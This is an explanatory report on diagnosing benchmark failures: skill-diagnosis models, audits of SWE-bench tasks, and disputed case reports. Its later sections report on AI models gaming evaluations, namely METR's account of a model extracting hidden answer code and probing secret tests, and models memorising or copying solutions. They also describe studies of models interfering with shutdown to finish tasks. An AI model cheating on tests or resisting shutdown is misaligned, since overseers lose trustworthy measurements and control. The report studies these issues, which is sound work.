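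The DINA model (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") assumes that a system needs all of an item's listed skills. It also allows for two kinds of error. The slip rate, s, is the chance that a system with all the required skills fails anyway. The guess rate, g, is the chance that a system without all of them passes. The model is:

η = Π αₖ^(qₖ)

P(pass) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

Here αₖ is 1 if the system has skill k, and qₖ is 1 if the item requires it. The product η is 1 if the system has every required skill and 0 otherwise, so the chance of passing is 1 − s in the first case and g in the second.

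Suppose the only skills are retrieval and arithmetic, with a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20% on every item. The expected pass rates are:

| Skills the system has | Items that need both | Retrieval-only items | Arithmetic-only items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Retrieval | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Arithmetic | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If every item needs both skills, the last three types of system form an ambiguity group, and more items of the same kind won't separate them. Adding retrieval-only items identifies the systems that can retrieve, but the suite also needs arithmetic-only items to distinguish a system with only arithmetic from one with neither skill.

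A few results on both kinds of single-skill item can provide strong evidence about which skills a system lacks. If the four types of system are equally common, a system that passes one retrieval item and fails one arithmetic item has a 73% chance of lacking only arithmetic. The chance rises to 94% if it passes two retrieval items and fails two arithmetic items, and to 99% with three of each.

The example also shows that discrimination can be misleading. If a suite has eight items that need both skills, two that need only retrieval and two that need only arithmetic, there are no slips or guesses, and the four types of system are equally common, then the correlation between an item and the rest of the suite is 0.98 for items that need both skills and 0.57 for the others. The single-skill items therefore look weakest by this measure, although they are the ones that could explain a failure.

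### How many single-skill items a suite needs

A Q-matrix is complete if every possible combination of skills leads to different expected results. Under DINA, this is true if and only if each skill has at least one item that requires that skill alone. Köhn and Chiu, in *Assessing the Completeness of the Q-Matrix in Cognitively Diagnostic Modeling*, credit this rule to Chiu, Douglas and Li's *Cluster Analysis for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2009). They give an example with three skills and three items, where each item requires a different pair of skills. The eight possible combinations of skills produce only five patterns of expected results, because a system with one skill has the same expected results as a system with none.

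Completeness depends on the model as well as the items. If each skill improves a system's chances even when the system lacks the others, the same three items can separate all eight combinations. Real items may fall somewhere between this pattern and DINA. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle about people trading books that requires a system to follow the order of events and keep track of who has which book. Systems estimated to have both skills passed it 74% of the time, those with only one passed 33% or 22% of the time, depending on the skill, and those with neither passed 10% of the time. These results mostly fit DINA, but having one skill helped somewhat.

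Evaluators usually have to estimate the slip and guess rates from the same results, which requires more items. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved that the results can determine these rates, along with how common each combination of skills is, only if the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

- It is complete.
- At least three items require each skill.
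- After setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have identical columns in the rest of the Q-matrix.

A suite can easily fail the last condition. Gu and Xu simulated a ten-item test with one item for each of two skills and eight that need both. The true guess rate was 20% for every item. Even with 100,000 simulated test-takers, two sets of estimates fitted the results equally well. One gave guess rates of about 20% for both single-skill items, and the other gave 32% and 5%. Adding a second item for either skill would solve the problem. The smallest two-skill test that meets all the conditions has five items, for example two for retrieval, two for arithmetic and one that needs both.

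Evaluators who know the Q-matrix can check these conditions before running any system. Estimating the Q-matrix from the results doesn't remove the need for single-skill items, because *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) shows that some combinations of skills remain indistinguishable if the true Q-matrix is incomplete. Partial credit doesn't remove the need either, since *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models* (2023) gives the same conditions for graded scores.

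### Skill profiles of language models

In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) fitted DINA to the results of 2,765 language models on 903 hard competition maths problems. They grouped the problems by the similarity of their text and solutions, which gave 28 skills and a first draft of the Q-matrix. They then used the test results to revise the draft. For example, the draft listed one problem about the distance to a curve under "range of functions", and the revision added "solve equations", which the solution requires.

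In the fitted model, a system with every skill that an item needed still failed it about half the time on average, and a system missing at least one of them passed about 15% of the time. One failed item is therefore weak evidence of a missing skill, because a fail is less than twice as likely when a skill is missing as when none is.

Liu and colleagues also ran simulations in which the DINA model generated the data. With 30 skills, 1,000 items and slip and guess rates of 30%, the method classified 98% of individual skills correctly but got a system's whole profile right only about 61% of the time. With 2,000 items, that rose to 94%. Their real benchmark had fewer items than either simulation and a higher slip rate, so many of the 28-skill profiles probably contain mistakes. Liu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.96 between models' average mastery and their plain accuracy as evidence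 that the profiles are valid. This shows that average mastery agrees with accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the differences between skills are real.

Predicting results on new items is a better test of a profile. Arda and colleagues used 3,811 language models and 9,523 items from five benchmarks. They had GPT-4o-mini list the skills that each item needs and grouped the answers into 100 skills. Three annotators reviewed 780 skill-item pairs, and in 84% of them a majority agreed that the item needed the skill. They didn't check whether the lists left out any skills.

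The researchers used a neural network instead of DINA to give each system a score from 0 to 1 on every skill. Within a typical system, these scores had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on new items for each skill. Some skills are easier than others, though, and some systems are better at everything, so the researchers compared systems on one skill at a time and controlled for overall accuracy. The average correlation fell to 0.35, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled which new items belonged to which skill. It fell to 0.02 when they controlled for accuracy on the benchmarks' own 38 subtasks, so the 100 skill scores predicted almost nothing that the existing subtask scores didn't.

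The profiles were more useful for choosing which system should answer each new item. Choices based on skills gave the right answer 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest system. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) reports a similar gain of 3% across 12 datasets. But the method did badly on an unfamiliar kind of test. When Arda and colleagues left two benchmarks out of training, including IFEval, which tests instruction following, the systems chosen for IFEval items were right 41% of the time. Choosing at random would have given 44%, and the strongest system scored 73%.

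Naming the skills seems to make profiles more stable. When the researchers retrained their network, each skill's new scores correlated with the previous ones at 0.96 on average. A comparable network with unnamed dimensions reached only 0.10 to 0.43, even after they rotated its dimensions to match as closely as possible. However, smaller studies may not be able to train such networks. *From Scores to Skills* (2025), which applies cognitive diagnosis to financial language models, warns that neural versions can overfit when there are few systems and many skills.

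### From a weak skill to better training data

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down without estimating hidden skills. A language model describes the ability each item tests, and software groups similar descriptions into a tree. "Algebra", for example, might divide into basic operations and abstract algebra. At each branch, the method tests whether the system's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a branch as a weakness only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are also weak, so a problem with abstract algebra isn't reported as a problem with algebra in general. On one maths benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

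The researchers identified weaknesses using one part of a benchmark and checked them on another. The systems did worse on new items in these areas than on those in areas picked by two earlier methods. The researchers also generated training data aimed at the weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Training on this data raised the model's accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on the same amount of data based on a general description of the benchmark. Data aimed at the weaknesses identified by the two earlier methods led to smaller gains, so the improvement didn't come just from giving the data generator a specific topic.

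This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed something and measured the effect. The experiment shows that the weaknesses were useful targets for training, but not what caused them. More practice could help whether the model didn't know the method, made careless mistakes or misunderstood how to present the answer.

### When a weak skill is a scoring problem

Items with low scores can have something in common other than the skill they require. Zeng and colleagues applied their method to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below much weaker models on a group of items about ethical and sensitive communication. Many of these items were toxic requests, and the two models appeared weak because voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

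Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found a similar problem in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their method adds a map to item response theory. It places every system and item on the map and lowers the predicted chance of success as the distance between them grows:

log-odds of a pass = system's ability + item's easiness − distance

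Items are close together on the map if the same systems do unexpectedly well on them. The researchers fitted the map to 1,348 language models and 5,761 items and found that, within several tasks, neighbouring items had the same correct answer. In "Web of Lies", which asks whether a person in a story tells the truth, items with the answer "Yes" formed one cluster and items with the answer "No" formed another.

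One model passed all 122 items whose correct answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose correct answer was "No", while another did the reverse. Their pass rates were 49% and 51%, so a breakdown by skill would have made both look equally poor at working out who was lying. More likely, each model gave the same answer every time, although the data recorded only whether an answer was correct.

Luo and colleagues tested how much of this kind of clustering came from the scoring method. Using the same prompts, they scored multiple-choice questions in two ways, by the probabilities that a model gave to the option labels, such as "(A)" and "(B)", and by the probabilities it gave to the full text of the options. They measured clustering by correct answer on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means that all neighbouring items share an answer. Label scoring gave 0.06 more clustering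 than text scoring with 17 models and 0.09 more with 18. The scoring method therefore caused some of the clustering, but not a large share of it.

They also tried to correct for the problem statistically, by estimating each model's tendency to do better on certain answers and removing it from the score. On BIG-Bench Hard, this moved one model from 344th place to 97th and another from 396th to 814th. But in the 17-model experiment, a correction of this kind made the rankings from label scoring agree less with those from scoring unlabelled text, and the correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88. If an evaluator suspects that label scoring is distorting the results, rescoring the answers is safer than adjusting for it afterwards.

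### The case for aggregate scores

Dividing a benchmark into skills leaves fewer items for each score. The standard error of a pass rate p on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a pass rate of one half, the standard error for 90 items is 0.05, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points. For 12 items, the standard error is 0.14 and the interval is about ±28 points. Many skills have even fewer items. In Arda and colleagues' data, 36 of the 100 skills had fewer than ten.

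Looking at many skills also makes chance findings likely. Suppose a system has a true pass rate of 50% on each of 20 skills, and each skill has 12 items. The system has a 7% chance of passing three or fewer items (25% or less) on any given skill, and a 78% chance of scoring that low on at least one of the 20. A developer who saw such a score might spend weeks fixing a weakness that doesn't exist. A new set of items would then probably show an apparent improvement to about 50%, whatever the developer had done.

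The usual protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 skills and a one-sided level of 5%, the result for each skill has to be significant at the 0.25% level. On 12 items, the system would have to fail every one to count as significantly below 50%. On 90 items, passing 31 or fewer would be enough.

Arda and colleagues used this correction when they compared 81 base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The average skill score differed by more than 0.01 for 74 of the 100 skills, but only 14 differences remained significant. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of branches they test. They suggest allowing for it when choosing the accuracy threshold, which leaves the user to decide by how much.

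Another argument for aggregate scores is that most skills are correlated across models. Arda and colleagues cite metabench, a study of about 5,000 language models in which a single underlying factor explained 79% of the variance across six benchmarks. A model that does badly on algebra probably does badly on geometry too, and its overall score already reflects that.

However, a strong general factor is partly a result of comparing very weak models with very strong ones. Developers usually choose between models of similar strength, and the remaining differences matter more in those comparisons. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights* compares three models whose overall accuracies differed by only 0.4%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18% more accurate than the other two, on average, at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. In Luo and colleagues' data, two models differed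 by 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but exactly one of them was right on 2,158 of the items. Total scores don't show differences like these, which are unlikely to be just noise with that many items.

### Partial pooling

Evaluators don't have to choose between an overall score and a noisy score for each skill. Partial pooling combines them, giving more weight to the skill's own results when it has more items. In its simplest form:

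estimate = w × skill score + (1 − w) × overall score

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the system's true pass rates across skills, and σ is the standard error of the skill score. Suppose the overall score is 50%, τ is 10 percentage points and a skill scores 25%. If that score comes from 12 items, w is about 0.32 and the estimate is 42%. With 90 items, w is 0.78 and the estimate is 30%. The developer sees a possible weakness in both cases but has much less reason to act on the one with 12 items.

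Arda and colleagues apply a more elaborate version to new systems. They start with the average profile of 3,048 earlier systems and adjust it as the new system answers items. If two skills usually went together in the earlier systems, an answer that tests one also changes the estimate for the other. They tested this on 200 systems by predicting each one's score on five benchmarks. With ten randomly chosen answers, the average error was 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for simply counting correct answers. With 100 answers, it was 6 points compared with 11. Using the average profile alone, with no answers from the new system, gave an error of 9.5 points, which was still lower than the error from counting 100 answers.

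Pooling can hide an isolated fault. If an agent has lost its cancellation tool, it may fail all 12 cancellation items and perform normally on everything else. With the weights from the example above, pooling would raise its cancellation score from 0% to about 34%. Earlier systems had the tool, so their results would also make it seem that an agent that does well elsewhere should be able to cancel bookings. Pooling works best for gradual differences in ability. For sudden failures after a change to the harness, it makes more sense to look at the raw results for the affected items and run more of them.

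### What shortened benchmarks lose

Running thousands of items on every new system is expensive, but evaluators can use item response theory to choose a smaller set. Items are usually chosen by their Fisher information, which is a²P(1 − P) for the model above. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that this value is highest for items with high discrimination and a difficulty close to the system's ability. According to Arda and colleagues, metabench used this approach to reduce six benchmarks to under 3% of their combined items.

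This is a good way to estimate overall ability, but it can remove the items needed for diagnosis. In the 12-item example, a team that kept the eight items with the highest discrimination would keep every item that needs both skills and drop the other four. The shortened test would still separate systems with both skills from the rest, but it would no longer show whether a failing system lacked retrieval, arithmetic or both.

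Arda and colleagues come closest to measuring this loss. They estimated each system's skill profile from a limited number of answers and compared it with a profile based on all 7,618 available answers. "Adaptive" means the method chose each item based on the results so far.

| Answers | How the items were chosen | Average error in benchmark scores | Correlation with the full skill profile |
|---|---|---|---|
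| 20 | adaptive | 6.1 points | 0.42 |
| 100 | random | 6.1 points | 0.45 |
| 100 | adaptive | 5.3 points | 0.53 |
| 500 | adaptive | 4.6 points | 0.66 |
| 7,618 | all items | 4.2 points | – |

With answers to 100 adaptively chosen items, the error in the predicted benchmark scores was about one point higher than with all 7,618. But the skill profile from those 100 answers had a correlation of 0.53 with the full profile. A short test can therefore predict scores almost as well as the full benchmark while recovering much less of the detail about skills. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the full profiles, since many skills had few items.

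The adaptive rule also wasn't designed for diagnosis. It gives priority to items with an uncertain result and items that involve several skills, but under DINA, a fail on a multi-skill item doesn't show which skill is missing. The rule still did better than random selection on both measures, but one that prioritised single-skill items might recover more of the profile.

Nobody seems to have tested a full AI benchmark and a shortened version on systems with known faults. Such a test would be fairly simple. A researcher would plant faults in an agent, run both versions on each faulty copy, and count how many faults share a signature in each version. A team that needs a shorter suite before then can borrow Shukoor and Agrawal's approach to circuits. The team would first choose the items that best preserve the overall score, then add back enough single-skill items to meet Gu and Xu's conditions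 for the skills it cares about.

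## Case reports: disputed failures and faulty tests

Item-by-item statistics can show that a task is odd, but someone has to examine the task to find out why. In the following five cases, researchers had to decide whether a bad result came from the model, its instructions or the test.

### Puzzles that became too large

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may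 be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. The models mostly failed with three or more pairs. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by Claude Opus, proposed two other causes. The first was that some solutions were too long for the experiments' limit of 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A move takes about ten tokens, so the 32,767 moves for 15 disks would take about 328,000, five times the limit. The second was that some of the river crossings were impossible. If the boat holds three people, no more than five pairs can cross, but the study had counted failures on puzzles with six or more.

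Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles were impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version of the paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But neither the impossible puzzles nor the token limit explains the failures on smaller puzzles. Three pairs can cross the river in 11 moves, and the full list of moves for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short. In one replication, a model stopped partway "to avoid making this too long".

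This leaves at least three possible causes of the Tower of Hanoi failures. The table shows the results each would produce on four tests, and what researchers observed on large puzzles.

| Cause | Full list of moves | Full list, method supplied | Program instead of a list | A few moves at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the method | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Avoids or can't fit a long answer | fail | fail | pass | pass |
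| Makes mistakes while carrying out the moves | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Observed | fail | fail | pass | fail |

Shojaee and colleagues ran the second test by putting the method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same size. For the third, Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figure, because the budget did not cover enough trials. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues ran the fourth in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), repeatedly showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asking only for the next few moves. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

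Both the results and the lists of moves fit the third cause. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. In a similar example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model without extended reasoning, made its first illegal move at step 23 of a 127-move puzzle, continued, and wrote at move 63 that it had finished. A tendency to keep answers short would explain a list that stops early, but not an illegal move.

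However, no model took all four tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model to take the fourth, was not in the original study. A model can also easily fail the fourth test through occasional mistakes. If a model needed 26 requests to solve an eight-disk puzzle and answered each correctly 95% of the time, it would complete only 26% of the puzzles.

Occasional mistakes can also look like a collapse in reasoning. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each move right would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles and 8% of eight-disk puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues answered the related objection that models fail at long answers because they choose each token partly at random. They set DeepSeek-R1 to always choose the likeliest token, and it failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18% of puzzles with random choice. Randomness is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but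 a model can make mistakes without it. A constant error rate also doesn't fit all the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

The results for River Crossing were different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, and it reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with a boat for two, including on the three-pair puzzle that had defeated most of the earlier models. The earlier failures at three pairs were therefore real, but they were a limitation of particular models, not of reasoning models in general. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about current ones.

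The two sides still disagree about what counts as solving the puzzle. Lawsen treats a correct program as evidence of intact reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues compare using such tools to using software in a maths exam meant to test understanding. They also point out that solutions to these puzzles probably appear in the models' training data, so a model could produce the program from memory. More trials wouldn't settle this, because the two sides want to measure different abilities.

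### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

In each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a software problem and must write a repair that passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) starts with a slowdown in progress, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Either the remaining tasks were too hard for the models, or the tasks were flawed.

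OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read type hints, and its tests imported a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentioned that name, so a correct repair that used another name failed.
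- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One came from a repair that fixed three problems at once. The description covered one of them and the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where flawed tests are likely to be most common. It represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the best model's 80.9%. That ceiling would explain much of the slowdown.

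But some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. To test for memorisation more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. A pass, like a failure, can therefore have more than one cause, and a model that remembers the answer can hide a faulty test by passing it.

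OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, it withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

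| Review of the 286 flagged tasks | Judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that could run the code, with a final decision by a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

From these figures, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The reviewers found the same kinds of overly strict tests and missing requirements as in the first audit, along with misleading descriptions and tests so incomplete that a partial repair could pass. The engineers named incomplete tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review did so for 4.1%. So even careful reviewers who could see the whole task did not always agree on what was wrong with it. The two reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion.

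The best model's score suggests that models were passing many of the broken tasks. It scored 80.3%, which means it passed 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken and 482 are sound, it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Even if only 200 are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Incomplete tests, memorisation or copying could explain some of these passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

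OpenAI conducted both audits and sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures. But it had also helped create SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-bench Pro, so it was admitting its own mistakes too. Readers can check the examples it published, but the overall percentages depend on its reviewers' judgement.

A more direct way to check a set of tests is to run it on several correct solutions and several wrong ones. *TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with tests that AI agents had written for 300 programming tasks. The usual check requires the tests to fail on the unrepaired program and pass on one reference solution. The best agent's tests passed this check for 59.67% of tasks, but for 28.00% when they also had to accept four other correct solutions and reject five wrong ones.

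AI agents wrote these tests, so the result doesn't show how often the human-written tests in SWE-bench make the same mistakes. It does show that agreement with one reference solution is weak evidence that a test is sound. The method is also partly circular, because Li and colleagues used the original benchmarks' tests to decide which solutions were correct. But they first had two experts check those tests for problems, and they excluded tasks with unresolved doubts.

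### When every agent fails

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested AI agents on 41 kinds of electrical engineering task. A program checks each answer by recalculating the physics, so a persuasive explanation can't earn a pass. The three agents each used a different model in a different harness (Codex, Cursor and OpenCode). All three scored close to the maximum, but on one task they gave the same answer and the grader rejected it.

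The task was to find the damaged section of a power line from customer complaints and from indicators that register a fault current passing through them. Suppose a line has indicators at points 1, 2 and 3, and the damage is between points 2 and 3. The current flows through points 1 and 2 to reach the damage, so only those two indicators should register it. The grader had an off-by-one error and treated damage there as triggering the third indicator too. If only the first two registered a current, the grader would place the damage one section too early, between points 1 and 2.

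The agents could have made the same mistake about how the indicators work, the task could have been ambiguous, or the grader could have been wrong. Trashchenkov compared the agents' answer and the grader's with the evidence in the task. The agents' answer fitted the indicators and the complaints, while the grader's contradicted the indicators.

The benchmark's own checks had missed the error. One check required a reference solver to pass every task, but Trashchenkov had built the solver from the same function as the grader, so it made the same mistake. Checking that a reference solution passes is a useful control, as in ProbeAgent's screening of new tasks, but only if the solution doesn't depend on the grader. Trashchenkov had also worked out answers by hand for three of the 41 kinds of task, but not for the kind with the error.

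Trashchenkov draws a general rule from such cases that if every agent fails a task in the same way, evaluators should first suspect and inspect the task or the grader. Trashchenkov also used the rule to find several faulty task descriptions, with problems including unstated conventions and graders that were too strict about acceptable answers. The agents succeeded after Trashchenkov corrected the descriptions, which confirmed that the flaws had caused the failures.

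A unanimous failure is stronger evidence of a faulty test when agents rarely fail sound ones. Suppose 5% of tasks are faulty, and a faulty task always makes all three agents fail. If each agent also fails 5% of the sound tasks, independently of the others, a unanimous failure is over 99% likely to mean a faulty task. If each agent fails half of the sound tasks, the probability drops to 30%. Trashchenkov warns that the rule stops working as a benchmark gets harder. Someone then has to recalculate the answers independently.

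Agents can also share a weakness, since models learn from similar data and often make similar mistakes. If each agent fails 5% of the sound tasks but they all fail the same ones, a unanimous failure is only 51% likely to mean a faulty task. In Trashchenkov's benchmark, all three agents failed in the same way on a task about scheduling energy storage, and inspection showed that the task was sound.

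The rule also misses many faulty tests. If one agent passes because it remembers the answer, the agents no longer all fail, and GPT-5.2 could have passed this way on the 31 almost impossible coding tasks. The rule also covers only failures, so it misses graders that accept bad work. A team could look for those graders with a similar rule that flags tasks a weak agent passes and strong ones fail.

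### Three time horizons for one model

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon" by giving it software tasks of different lengths. The time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to complete tasks on which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

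| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests checked. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

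A cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't, and counting it as a success assumes it could, so the true figure for honest work should lie between the first and last estimates, apart from sampling error. Leaving out the cheating runs assumes the model would have done as well on them as on similar runs without cheating, so the estimate will be too high if the model tends to cheat when it is stuck. Leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

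The choice also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, it would be far ahead of both.

A low time horizon can thus come from a lack of ability or from a disposition to break the rules. The instructions could also contribute, as METR believes that the wording of the tasks and the prompts in its harness can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators could separate these causes by closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks, or by stating the rules more clearly and checking whether the cheating stops. If the model then solved the tasks honestly, it had the ability all along. They could also record each run as an honest success, a failure or cheating, rather than combining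 these results in a single score.

METR's post doesn't include such a rerun. METR says none of the three figures is a robust measure of what the model can do. It relied on other evidence, including scores on other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Some of that evidence was confidential, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says their review did not lead it to change its conclusions.

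### Shutdown and unclear instructions

In more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. One possible explanation is self-preservation, in which the model tries to stay on for its own sake. Another is that the instructions to finish the task and to allow the shutdown conflict, and the model puts the task first.

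In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind built a similar test to separate these explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through it learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers used a strict standard. Any response other than asking for the next problem straight away counted as non-compliance, even if the model only looked around first. They ran each version 1,000 times:

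| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown if one is announced | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing the shutdown has priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same priority, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

A strong drive for self-preservation should have shown up in the last two versions, especially when the model expected to be replaced. Unclear priorities explain all five results. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs of each of the last three versions. These results don't prove that the models would always comply, because even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

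The clearer instructions specified which instruction took priority, and also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because it had sometimes stopped acting altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining what to do rather than from settling which instruction came first.

Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it may also have taken the shutdown message for part of the challenge. This possibility came up in 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance notice, and in 89% of the much smaller number of non-compliant runs with the first, weaker instruction. A model that treats the message as a puzzle may try to get around it even if it has no drive to preserve itself.

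The original researchers replied that they had never claimed the models wanted to survive, and agreed that a drive to finish the task was a large part of the explanation. But in their tests, giving the shutdown instruction priority had not ended the resistance in every model. The Google DeepMind team tried those prompts in its own setup and found that they worked less well than the team's own prompts. *Incomplete Tasks* also reports that behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Surprisingly, models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

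Other researchers objected to the distinction itself. A system that must stay on to finish its task has a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever the task is. They argued that avoiding shutdown for this reason is the behaviour to worry about, and that an instruction about shutdown won't prevent other unwanted shortcuts that nobody thought to forbid. The Google DeepMind team agreed that its instructions were not a general solution, as it had used them to find out what caused the behaviour in this one test.

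The model may also have a weak preference for staying on. If clear instructions always outweighed this preference, so that it affected the model's choice only when the instructions conflicted, all five versions would give the same results as before. The two explanations form an ambiguity group for this set of tests. To separate them, researchers would need to test the model when no task is at stake and it may freely choose whether to stay on.

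### How common is each cause?

Case reports can show that a cause is real but not how common it is, because people investigate and publish failures that look strange or matter to them. The audits cover more cases but have the same problem. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found about 82 flawed, but didn't audit the other 362. In principle, the flawed share of the whole benchmark could be anywhere from 16% to 89%. The SWE-bench Pro audit likewise didn't review in detail the 445 tasks that its filter hadn't flagged.

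Reviewing a random sample would narrow the range and take only modest effort. If reviewers checked 100 of the 362 remaining tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found ten flawed, the best estimate for the whole benchmark would be about 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 29%. The sample would include tasks that models usually pass, so it could also reveal graders that accept bad work, which an audit of failures alone is likely to miss.
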